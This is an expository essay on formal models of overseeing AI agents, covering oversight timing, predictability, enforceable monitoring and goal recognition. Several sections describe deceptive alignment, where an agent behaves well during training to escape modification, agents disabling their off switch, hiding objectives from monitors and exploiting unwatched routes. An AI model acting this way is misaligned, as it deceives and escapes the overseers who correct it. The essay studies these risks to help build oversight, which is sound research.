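# Formal models of overseeing AI agents, and how they could benchmark oversight methods

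## The basic model: an agent, an overseer, and what each can see and do

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and selects actions that steer it toward some target. Oversight means watching such an agent and intervening when it pursues the wrong one. The overseer may be a person, an organisation or another program. A formal model of oversight describes both parties mathematically, so that researchers can ask precisely when an overseer can recognise a bad target and stop the agent in time. Such a model could also be the basis for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing oversight methods.

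The problem appears even in a very small setting. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run through randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour so that it collects more of a numerical reward. They then put the agent into mazes where a yellow gem and a red diagonal line replaced the yellow line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which the red line lay in its way).

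Suppose the developers of this agent wanted it to reach lines, and the gem is harmful. Anyone who watched the training saw the agent reach the yellow line in maze after maze and had no reason to stop it. In the new maze, the overseer has only until the agent reaches the gem to notice that something is wrong.

In October 2023, AI alignment researcher Paul Colognese published a short model of this situation with two parties, an agent and an overseer.

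### The agent

Colognese's agent has sensors that observe the environment, actuators that act on it, and an action-selection mechanism between them. "Action-selection mechanism" is a deliberately loose name for whatever the agent uses to choose what to do. The agent is potentially dangerous because this mechanism robustly steers the world into a set of target states.

A mechanism of this kind can be very simple. In *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*, Colognese describes a maze planner with a separate world model and value function. For every possible sequence of moves up to some length, the world model predicts where the mouse will end up. The value function scores each predicted ending as −(|x_mouse − x_star| + |y_mouse − y_star|), the negative of the horizontal plus vertical distance to a yellow star, so the highest possible score is 0, when the mouse is on the star.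 The planner picks the sequence with the highest score. If the red gem's coordinates replace the star's, the same planner goes to the gem. Because the world model doesn't depend on the target, the planner navigates just as competently when the target is bad.

Colognese usually assumes that a dangerous agent will have a world model and some capacity to plan. In 2023 this rested on an informal argument that nothing could act competently over long horizons in a complex environment without them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of the claim about world models in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. This also quantifies "robustly", which Colognese's version does not. An algorithm can use the agent's choices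 alone to estimate the probability P of any one-step change in the environment, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the maximum error is about 0.075.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment. The theorem does not show that the agent plans. It also doesn't cover the maze runner above, because the proof needs an agent that can pursue many goals and the maze runner pursues only one kind of object.

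### The overseer

The overseer is also a kind of agent, because it has its own preferences about which states the world should be in. Its sensors must observe the agent's behaviour and may also observe the agent's internals. For a neural network, these are the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The overseer's actuators must be able to affect the agent, for instance by shutting it down or training it further.

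The overseer knows how the agent is built, has access to what it has observed and done, and can look inside it during training and after deployment, but may not understand this information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. Both receive identical data, but the operator cannot interpret the cloud of points, while the drone may infer from it the size and distance of every object nearby. An overseer with a complete record of a network's activations may be equally unable to interpret them.

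Colognese's two examples of intervention are among the more drastic ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and illustrates it with an AI tool that reads medical scans. A radiologist who notices a false positive can change the report, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Both are interventions, but stopping the whole system is much more disruptive than replacing one action.

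The overseer's task is to identify the agent's target, judge it, and act before the agent achieves it. An earlier essay by Colognese, *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, calls these three abilities detection, evaluation and control.

### The model in symbols

The usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

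The maze in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is a convenient example. It is an 8 by 8 grid. The state consists of the maze's layout and the positions of the agent and the objects. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall changes nothing. Reaching the goal object earns +1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns −0.1. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 200 moves, the episode ends.

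A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the total reward the agent could collect by following it. Suppose the goal is six moves away. An agent that walks straight there collects −0.1 five times and then +1, a total of 0.5. An agent that never arrives collects −20. If the agent walks straight there nine times in ten and otherwise wanders until time runs out, its policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.55. Rare failures can therefore make the expected utility negative even when the agent usually succeeds. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Many versions of the model also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less.

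Colognese stated the oversight model in words. Translated into this setting, it needs seven symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the environment | the layout and where the agent, line and gem are |
| A | the agent's actions | up, down, left, right |
| π | the agent's policy | the trained network's rule for choosing a move |
| T | the target set, a subset of S | every state in which the agent is at the gem |
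| U | the overseer's utility, a number for each state | high at the line, low at the gem |
| O | the overseer's possible observations | the maze, the moves so far, perhaps the activations |
| I | the interventions, including doing nothing | let it run, stop it, retrain it |

The agent achieves its target when the state enters T, and the target is bad when U is low there. This definition suits a maze, where the agent only has to arrive. It suits a thermostat less well, because a thermostat has to keep the room at the target temperature, not just reach it once. Richens and colleagues express more complex goals as ordered sequences of sub-goals, each with a time condition such as "next" or "eventually".

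The overseer also needs a policy, a rule that maps observations in O to an intervention in I. It should choose the intervention with the highest expected utility, calculated as before but with U in place of the agent's reward. However, O does not include T, the agent's target. A standard model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the decision-maker sees only signals that depend on it. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies this model to AI agents that are unsure about their environment. The overseer has the same problem, and the state hidden from it includes the agent's target.

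### Why behaviour alone may mislead

Colognese gives two reasons for an overseer not to rely on the agent's behaviour, the obvious signal. The first is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The second is deceptive alignment, in which an agent with a goal of its own behaves as its trainers wish because it expects them to modify it if it doesn't.

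The maze runner is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and Friedl and colleagues formalise what went wrong. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition used in training. For example, it is ambiguous between "reach the yellow line" and "reach the yellow thing" if every yellow thing in training is a line. They prove that if a training method is indifferent among all the agents that perform optimally in training, and the two functions diverge badly elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The result does not establish how often this happens.

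Brown and Young trained 108 such agents, in one or two stages, to seek objects of a particular colour and shape, and then offered each agent 276 pairings of objects. Nothing in the training settled how an agent should choose between two objects, but one score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage also survived a second stage with a different goal. At least in these mazes, knowing only the most recent training objective would have given an overseer a poor idea of what the agent would seek.

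Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, but someone had to know to vary the coin's position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the intended goal and pursuing its stand-in lead to different behaviour there. An overseer who has seen the agent only on non-distinguishing levels, however many, has no behavioural evidence about which goal it learned.

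Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show a more general limit in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure influences, and an observer knows exactly how its decisions turn out for ordinary patients. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. They construct two internal models of the world that agree on everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. Further observation in the old setting could not show which model the AI has. They also derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. Roughly, this becomes easier the more often the new circumstances already occurred in the old data.

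Deceptive alignment is worse for the overseer because the agent has a reason to make its behaviour uninformative. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example on a 3 by 3 grid. The trainers want the agent to go to corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two of five runs are training, and the trainers can modify the agent only after each of those. If it goes to B in training, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, they leave it alone and it reaches B in the other three. It therefore goes to A during training, as a well-behaved agent would.

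This argument about incentives assumes that the agent knows the whole arrangement, has a goal that extends beyond the current run, has some idea of what the training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Whether a given system meets these conditions is an open question. If it does, extra tests help little, because an agent that can tell a test from real use will pass them. This is why Colognese is interested in the agent's internals. To select actions that lead to its target, the agent must already be using some information about that target (internal target information), and an overseer might find this information in the internals before the outcome occurs.

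### What the model leaves undefined

Colognese presented the 2023 model as a first version and hoped a more refined one would help establish benchmarks for oversight methods. A benchmark needs quantities to set and to score, and the model includes few of them.

The model requires the overseer to detect a bad target before the agent achieves it, but doesn't otherwise represent time. It doesn't specify how many moves the agent makes while the overseer is looking, or how long a shutdown takes. It also doesn't mark the point of no return, the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the bad outcome, which may come well before the agent reaches the target. For example, if a door locks behind the agent halfway to the gem and cuts off access to the off-switch, the overseer has to intervene before the door locks.

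The model also doesn't quantify the computation and human attention needed to look inside a network, or the useful work lost when the overseer stops a harmless agent, though the overseer's preferences could in principle cover these losses. Nor does it include error rates. An overseer that shut down every agent on its first move would never let a bad target through, and the model as stated doesn't penalize the false alarms. Colognese's later sketch of a benchmark, *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, partly addresses this by requiring a method to raise the alarm before the outcome occurs when the model under test is bad, and to stay silent when it is not.

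The model's largest gap is that it leaves out how the agent responds to being watched. In the notation above, π depends on the state of the environment, which does not include the overseer. But in deceptive alignment, one of the two reasons for looking inside the agent, the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects the overseer to do. Once the agent can take O and I into account, its best policy depends on the overseer's policy, and vice versa. A decision process with a single decision-maker cannot represent this mutual dependence, so the problem becomes a game.

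## The conditions for stopping a bad target in time

An overseer can act too late even when the agent does not react to being overseen. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, Colognese argues that an overseer would prevent at least the worst outcomes if it detected every objective before the corresponding outcome occurred (detection), recognised which objectives would lead to irreversibly bad outcomes (evaluation), and shut the agent down before any of those objectives succeeded (control). Colognese deliberately leaves "objective" undefined, but it is roughly something inside the agent that corresponds to an outcome the agent is trying to produce.

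"Irreversibly bad" covers existential catastrophe, deception, and the removal of the overseer's ability to shut the agent down. The overseer can tolerate the agent occasionally achieving objectives that are bad but not irreversibly so, because it can still stop the agent afterwards and retrain it. Colognese sees some use in this, since the overseer may need examples of bad objectives to train against. To get an agent that mostly pursues good objectives, the overseer must also be able to either write objectives into the agent directly or select for good ones during training.

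### What the argument assumes

Much of the claim is true by definition. Colognese defines detection as coming before the outcome, and control as including the ability to stop the agent before it succeeds, so the agent must fail if the overseer has both and evaluates correctly. The open question is whether any overseer could have these abilities. Colognese's argument that one could rests on two assumptions, and the essay expresses doubt that either holds exactly as stated.

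One condition is that an agent produces an outcome only because it already has an internal objective corresponding to that outcome. This gives the overseer some time to find the objective, but how much depends on when the objective forms. In the maze planner described earlier, the star's coordinates are in the value function before the first move, so the overseer has the whole run to find them. If an agent forms a new objective halfway through a task, the overseer may have much less time.

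The other assumption is that the overseer loses control only if the agent has an objective of that kind. This is a strong assumption, because a cleaning robot that pulls out the wrong plug may cut the power to its own off switch without having any objective that concerns the switch. Colognese's essay makes an exception for such cases, where the overseer loses control "for other reasons", so the guarantee covers only losses that the agent aims at.

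Other unintended harms raise a similar problem. Suppose the maze agent is heading for the line, as its developers wanted, and its shortest route goes through a glass door. Colognese calls an objective bad if the outcome corresponding to it is bad, so this objective is fine. But the evaluation ability is broader, because it concerns what will happen if the agent *pursues* the objective. An overseer with this ability would foresee the broken door, but it would need to predict the agent's route and its side effects, which takes far more than knowing the target. Colognese accepts that the solution, as stated, only rules out bad outcomes that correspond to the agent's objectives.

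An agent's objectives can also change. It may pick up new ones from its environment, or its developers may want feedback to change them. A single inspection before release is then not enough, because the overseer has to start again with each new objective. A deceptive agent might also make its objectives unreadable to the overseer's tools. Colognese argues that the overseer must therefore find the deceptive objective before the agent hides it, which makes the deadline even earlier. The overseer could stop watching only if it could verify in advance that the agent would never pursue a bad objective. Colognese lists this as a separate ability and thinks that any AI acting without human oversight would eventually require it.

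Evaluation can fail even when detection works. The overseer may find an objective but be unable to work out what outcome it would lead to. Or it may see only part of the outcome. For example, a predicted video may show people who look happy without showing that someone forced them to look that way.

For this reason Colognese offers a weaker version. The overseer still detects every objective, but it shuts the agent down as soon as one appears that it can't evaluate as good. The overseer no longer needs to understand every objective, but it also shuts down many harmless agents and loses their work. Colognese suggests that agents with simple objectives might still be useful enough. However, the weaker version relaxes only the evaluation requirement, so an objective that the overseer doesn't detect gets past both versions.

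### The timing condition

Colognese's conditions all say "before", and together they amount to one inequality. Let t₀ be the time at which the agent acquires a bad target, d the time the overseer then needs to detect it, e the time to evaluate it, h the time for a halt to take effect, and t* the point of no return. The overseer succeeds only if

t₀ + d + e + h < t*

Suppose the maze agent starts ten moves from the gem and already has the gem as its target, so t₀ = 0. On move 6, a door locks and cuts off access to the off switch. If detection takes three moves, evaluation one and halting one, the total is 5 and the overseer is just in time. If the door locks on move 5, the overseer is too late, although the agent is still five moves from the gem.

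An overseer that has listed the forbidden targets beforehand only has to look the target up, so e is close to zero. If the overseer can pause the agent harmlessly, only detection and the pause have to happen before t*, and the evaluation can take as long as it needs. Pausing a car safely at motorway speed is harder than pausing an agent in a maze.

The point of no return often comes before the agent reaches its target, because an agent that has been switched off can't achieve much. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off on the way, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to disable its switch first. The same is true of almost any definite objective. Colognese's definition allows for this by counting the loss of the off switch as itself an irreversibly bad outcome. The overseer then has to detect the plan to disable the switch before the agent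 carries it out, and may have very little time to do so.

Even with a working switch, the overseer may act too late because the agent has already started something that will continue without it. If the agent has ordered a dangerous chemical, shutting the agent down does not cancel the delivery. An overseer who can also cancel orders has a later point of no return, t*, than one who can only stop the agent. So t* depends on the available interventions as well as on the agent.

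### Predicting an event from incomplete observations

*Paul Colognese's Shortform*, a set of brief notes, states that the overseer needs "predictive observations", which let it foresee what the agent will do. Control engineers have worked out exactly when such observations exist for a simpler kind of system, called a discrete-event system. It has a set of states, and events move it from one state to another. Sensors report only some of these events. The observer knows how the system works and wants to predict whether a particular event f, usually a fault, will occur. For an overseer, f could be the agent reaching its target or passing the point of no return.

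The standard definition of predictability comes from Genc and Lafortune, whose *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* appeared in 2009. Cassez and Grastien (2013), in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, restate it in the following form. Write π(w) for what the sensors report of a history w. The event f is predictable if there is a number n such that every f-free history w that f could immediately follow has an initial part t with this property:

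for every f-free history u and every continuation v of u, if π(u) = π(t) and v has at least n events, then v contains f.

A fault f is predictable if there is always a moment before f at which every f-free history that fits the observations leads to f within n events. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes predictability as the necessary and sufficient condition for predicting every fault without false alarms.

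*Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) models a small example, the start-up of an air heating unit with sensors for air flow, temperature and dust. In a normal start, the flow sensor reports first, then the temperature sensor, and then the flow sensor repeatedly. In a bad start, the dust sensor reports first. The fan then vibrates and clogs, which no sensor detects, and then the temperature sensor reports. The table shows both sequences and the observations that would remain without the dust sensor.

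| | Normal start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | flow, temperature, flow, flow... | dust, vibration, clog, temperature, flow... |
| Reports from all three sensors | flow, temperature, flow, flow... | dust, temperature, flow... |
| Reports without the dust sensor | flow, temperature, flow, flow... | temperature, flow... |

With all three sensors the clog is predictable, because a dust report occurs only in a bad start and the clog follows within two events. Without the dust sensor, the observer gets no reports until after the clog. A unit that has just been switched on and will run normally forever also gives no reports at first, so the observer can't predict the clog. The first report is the temperature, and since a normal start always begins with a flow report, the observer now knows that the fan has clogged. But by then the coil is overheating with no air passing over it, and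 the damage may be irreversible.

A prediction of f is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Cassez and Grastien also define Δ-predictability, which requires a warning at least Δ time units before f. They prove that a system has this property exactly when no series of observations fits both a run in which f could occur within Δ and a run that could continue forever without f. If f is the point of no return, the second half of the timing condition is that evaluation and halting must fit within the guaranteed warning, so e + h < Δ.

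A clock can give an observer more warning. In one of Cassez and Grastien's examples, an observer sees event a and then either b, after which f never happens, or c, after which f always happens. Event b always arrives before time 2, c arrives at time 3, and f happens between times 5 and 6. Without a clock, the observer has to wait for c, which leaves at least two time units of warning. With a clock, the observer can tell at time 2 that f will happen, because b has not arrived, and has at least three. A clock might also make up for the missing dust sensor in the heating unit, if the flow report in a normal start always arrived before a fan could clog.

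Slow communication has the opposite effect. If reports from the heating unit can arrive up to two events late, the dust report may reach the observer only as the fan clogs. Wang and colleagues still classify the clog as predictable under their definition for delayed observations, but an overseer would have no time to prevent it.

These definitions require the overseer to have a complete model of the system, which engineers can write for a heating unit but nobody can write for an agent with internet access. They also require the event to become inevitable at some point before it happens. If an agent might turn back at any moment, the overseer can never be certain that it will reach the gem, however close it gets. For an agent that heads steadily for one of several known goals, worst-case distinctiveness is a more suitable measure. It is the furthest the agent can get before its behaviour fits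 only one of those goals.

Predictability also fails if even one route to f gives no warning. *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems* (Miao, Jančar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker property that requires a definite warning on at least one route. In its example, the observer can predict the fault after seeing event a but not after seeing event b. They point out that this is useful where sensors are too expensive to install everywhere and some faults matter more than others. The weaker property is less reassuring when the system is an agent that might know which routes nobody is watching.

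If a system is not predictable, it may be possible to make it so. *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) designs supervisors that disable some of a system's events, so that a warning precedes every fault that can still occur. For an AI agent, this would mean blocking the actions that could lead to harm without warning. In the worst case, however, the time needed to compute such a supervisor grows exponentially with the size of the system.

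### Detecting the event afterwards

A system is diagnosable if the observer can detect every fault with certainty within some fixed number of events after it happens. Every predictable system is diagnosable, as Hu and colleagues note, but the reverse is false. The heating unit without its dust sensor is diagnosable because the temperature report reveals the clog one event later.

Diagnosis can help an overseer prevent a bad outcome if the event that counts as the fault, f, happens early enough. Finding out afterwards is too late if f is the agent reaching the gem, but it is what the overseer needs if f is the agent *acquiring* the gem as its target, which no outside sensor detects, provided the overseer finds out soon enough. Colognese's detection ability is this second kind of diagnosis with a deadline, and it lets the overseer predict the outcome from the objective it has diagnosed.

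Wang and colleagues include such a deadline by asking whether an observer of the heating unit, with all three sensors working, can always recognise the clog within three events. It can if reports are at most two events late, but not if they can be three events late, because by the deadline it may have received only the dust report, which also fits a fan that has not clogged yet. In the timing condition, a reporting delay adds to d.

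### What watching and halting can enforce

Even an overseer that sees every step the agent takes and can stop it before any of them can't enforce every rule, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The paper covers mechanisms that watch a program run and terminate it when it is about to break a rule, such as firewalls and the access controls of operating systems. A typical rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it halts the program if the program tries to send anything.

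Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold. First, whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Second, nothing later in the run can undo a violation. This condition is needed because the monitor has no access to later steps, and the run might end at the violation. Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Rules of this kind are called safety properties, and they say that some bad thing never happens.

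"The agent never reaches the gem" and "the agent never disables its off switch" are both safety properties. If the door in the maze locks on move 6, the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule, "the agent never goes through the door while heading for the gem". To enforce this rule, the monitor must know the agent's target.

Halting can't make an agent do anything useful. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the goods, but it can't ensure delivery, because the seller may stop. Halting also can't enforce rules that compare different runs. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different. Another such rule is that an agent must behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. A deceptively aligned agent breaks this rule, but an overseer that monitors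 only individual runs can't enforce it.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. It can limit how many execution steps a user waits for a resource, because it can stop the program from taking more steps, but it can't limit the wait in seconds, because it can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends Schneider's analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The overseer of the heating unit can't stop the fan from clogging. It can only switch the unit off beforehand, so it again has to predict the clog.

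Schneider also requires that the monitor have enough control over the program to stop it, that it receive a correct and complete account of the program's steps, and that the program be unable to tamper with it. An agent that can disable its off switch violates the first requirement. The second is hard to meet because there may be many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has found them all.

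A monitor that is too strict still enforces the original rule, because halting some harmless runs doesn't let any forbidden run through. Colognese's weaker version relies on the same fact. How many harmless agents an overseer should be prepared to stop depends on the value of each intervention.

Schneider's limits apply to monitors that see only the program's steps. An overseer that can also analyse the program itself has information about what the program might do next, so it may be able to enforce more, though there is still a limit for arbitrary programs.

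### The undecidability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm could reliably contain a superintelligent AI. The argument is based on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

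Given any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a program will cause harm could also determine whether T stops. No algorithm can do this for every T and I, so none can recognise every harmful program and clear every harmless one. This result applies to a superintelligent machine on the assumption that it could run any program at all.

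The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single method works for all programs. It leaves open whether an overseer can check a particular agent. The proof also concerns prediction before the program runs. An overseer watching the program in the proof would not need to know whether T stops. It could let T run and halt the program just before the harmful instruction, since "never execute this instruction" is a safety property. This works because the harm in the proof is a single recognisable step. If the harm built up over many ordinary steps, the overseer would again need prediction, to know which step was the last safe one.

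Alfonseca and colleagues add that an overseer will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. But the theorem does not determine which kind of error the overseer will make. If an overseer runs only programs it can prove harmless, and its proofs and definition of harm are correct, it will never approve a harmful program and all its errors will be false alarms.

The main reply to this argument is that an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, De Melo and colleagues (2024) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary systems, but propose building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, with an architecture that guarantees that the system halts. Engineers verify restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling. But Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions for superintelligent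 machines, which they think would have to be unrestricted to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a different objection to de Melo and colleagues. An algorithm can in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take impractically long. But if the system can rewrite itself, a safety certificate covers only the version checked, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will still be safe. Using a more capable AI as the checker doesn't help, because that AI would need checking too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such systems are no longer general.

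An overseer can still refuse any change that arrives without a proof. Schneider describes an existing technique of this kind called proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a given rule, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program. Gumbau Mezquita counts such techniques as sacrifices, since each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but it makes the problem a trade-off rather than an impossibility. The theorems don't establish how much useful work an agent could do within such limits. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would be too little, but that is a judgement about the problems society faces, not a result of computability theory.

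## Recognising the target from behaviour

An overseer that sees only an agent's moves can't identify a bad target while those moves still fit a harmless one. How long this ambiguity lasts determines the detection time in the timing condition, and it depends on the environment as well as the agent. In one maze the routes to the line and the gem separate at the first junction, while in another they overlap almost to the end. Researchers in automated planning study this problem as goal recognition and call the agent's target its goal.

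### Inferring a goal from observed actions

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a model of the environment and its actions, an initial state, a finite list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions. The sequence may have gaps, but the true goal is always on the list. The recogniser has to rank the candidates or give each one a probability.

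One efficient method uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The recogniser works out the landmarks of each candidate goal in advance, then scores the goal by the fraction of them that the agent has already taken. If the agent has taken 6 of the 8 landmarks for one goal and 3 of the 10 for another, the scores are 0.75 and 0.3, and the recogniser picks the first goal.

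Gusmão and colleagues compared this method with four language models on problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, each with about 14 candidate goals. A recogniser could return several goals if they tied for first place, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal was among them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
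|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |

The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, never reached 25%. GPT-OSS looks best when evidence is scarce, but this is partly because it named more goals. With 10% of the actions, it named 4.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this to reliance on prior expectations about which goals are plausible. An overseer that relied on such expectations would judge an agent by the goals such agents usually have, and would miss an agent with an unusual goal.

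These figures are weak evidence about early detection. The experiment drew the visible actions at random from the whole plan, so even a 10% sample could include one of the last moves, whereas an overseer watching a live agent sees only the beginning. The figures are also averages over sample plans, but to know whether it can act in time, an overseer needs to know how long an agent's target could go unrecognised in the worst case.

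### Worst-case distinctiveness

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed a measure of this called worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), which is the furthest an agent can get in an environment before its goal becomes clear. They also studied how to change the environment so that the goal becomes clear sooner. In their main example, airport officials want to know whether a passenger is heading for the domestic or the international gates. The passenger enters a room at the bottom and moves one square at a time, vertically or horizontally. One set of gates is at the far left and the other at the far right. A passenger who takes a shortest route can walk straight up for four squares before having to turn towards one set of gates, so the room's WCD is 4.

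The general definition comes from the longer journal version, *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019). A plan is a complete sequence of actions from the start to a goal, and a path is the beginning of a plan. The definition needs two further ingredients:

- **Legal plans.** For each goal g, these are the plans that an agent heading for g might follow. If agents are optimal, only the cheapest plans are legal. If they have slack θ, every plan with a cost of at most C\*(g) + θ is legal, where C\*(g) is the cost of the cheapest plan.
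- **The sensor model.** This gives, for each action, the set of signals that the observer might receive when the agent takes it. One possible signal is the empty one, in which case the observer doesn't even know that the agent has acted.

A legal path is non-distinctive if it could produce a sequence of signals that a legal path to a different goal could also produce. WCD is the cost of the most expensive such path:

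WCD = max C(p), over all non-distinctive paths p

When every action costs 1, this is simply the largest number of steps an agent can take while its goal remains ambiguous.

Every prefix of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive. When the observer sees everything, a non-distinctive path is the beginning of a legal plan for one goal and of a legal plan for another, and any prefix of the path is the beginning of the same two plans. With imperfect sensors, the argument applies to the signals instead. If two paths can produce the same signals, then any initial part of one can produce the same signals as some initial part of the other.

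It follows that an agent whose goal has become clear can't make it ambiguous again, so each run has an ambiguous first part, which may be empty, followed by a revealing remainder. This result depends on the recogniser tracking which goals are still *possible*. Keren and colleagues point out that it fails for some recognisers that pick the most probable goal, because a path that is ambiguous to such a recogniser may have an unambiguous beginning.

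The theorem also makes WCD easier to compute, since a search can abandon any path as soon as it becomes distinctive. Checking paths one by one is still slow, so the faster method uses a planner, a program that finds the sequence of actions to a goal with the lowest total weight. Keren and colleagues give the planner two imaginary agents that start in the same place, one heading for each goal. While the two move together, the weight of each move is slightly reduced. Once they separate, they must continue separately, and each move has its full weight. The solution with the lowest total weight therefore keeps them together for as long as possible, and the number of moves they make together is the WCD.

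The discount must be small enough that no detour is worthwhile. In the airport example, any discount below 1/6 of a move works. If the agents have slack, the planner also gets a limit on the length of each agent's plan. If there are more than two goals, the planner solves the problem for every pair of goals and takes the largest result.

The maximum over all pairs of goals is slightly too pessimistic for an overseer because it includes pairs of bad goals. Confusing two bad goals does not matter if the overseer would stop the agent in either case. Only confusing a harmless goal with a bad one delays an intervention.

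### Redesigning the environment and the sensors

A single barrier directly in front of the airport entrance lowers the WCD from 4 to 0, because the passenger now has to turn left or right on the first move. The barrier doesn't lengthen the shortest route to any gate. Keren and colleagues require this for the passengers' convenience, but the requirement also rules out some changes that would make the target harder to recognise. For example, making everyone pass through the square to the right of the entrance would lengthen the shortest route to the left-hand gates and raise the WCD.

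The barrier works only on passengers who never waste a step. With two steps of slack, the WCD of the original room is 6, and the single barrier does nothing to reduce it. A passenger can step sideways, walk round the barrier, return to the middle and continue upwards. It takes three barriers to bring the WCD down to 0. (A later passage in the paper says that an increase of 2 requires four steps of slack, but two are enough if a passenger can step forward, back and forward again.)

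Missing sensors cause a different kind of ambiguity, in which the passenger may have committed to one goal without the observer noticing. In one variant of the airport, some squares near the entrance have no sensor. An optimal passenger can then take one step unseen even with the barrier in place, so the WCD is 1. Adding one sensor beside the entrance lowers it to 0 again.

Another variant has no barrier, and no sensor in the square to the right at the top of the room. A passenger heading for the right-hand gates can walk up four squares and take a fifth step unseen, so the WCD is 5. A passenger heading left still reveals the goal after four steps. Keren and colleagues therefore also define WCD separately for each goal, and an overseer would mainly want the value for the bad goal.

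Better sensors can never raise the WCD, because they leave the agent's legal plans unchanged and can only separate actions that previously looked alike. Sensors and restrictions can work together. In one example, a robot arranges blocks in one of two ways, and the observer can hear that it has done something but not what, so the observer can only count actions. The WCD is 3. A sensor on one of the blocks lowers it to 1. If the designers also restrict the robot's gripper so that it can only open wider, the robot has to lift that block first for one of the two goals, and the WCD falls to 0. With a software agent, the overseer might add a restriction by withholding a permission and a sensor by logging the files the agent opens.

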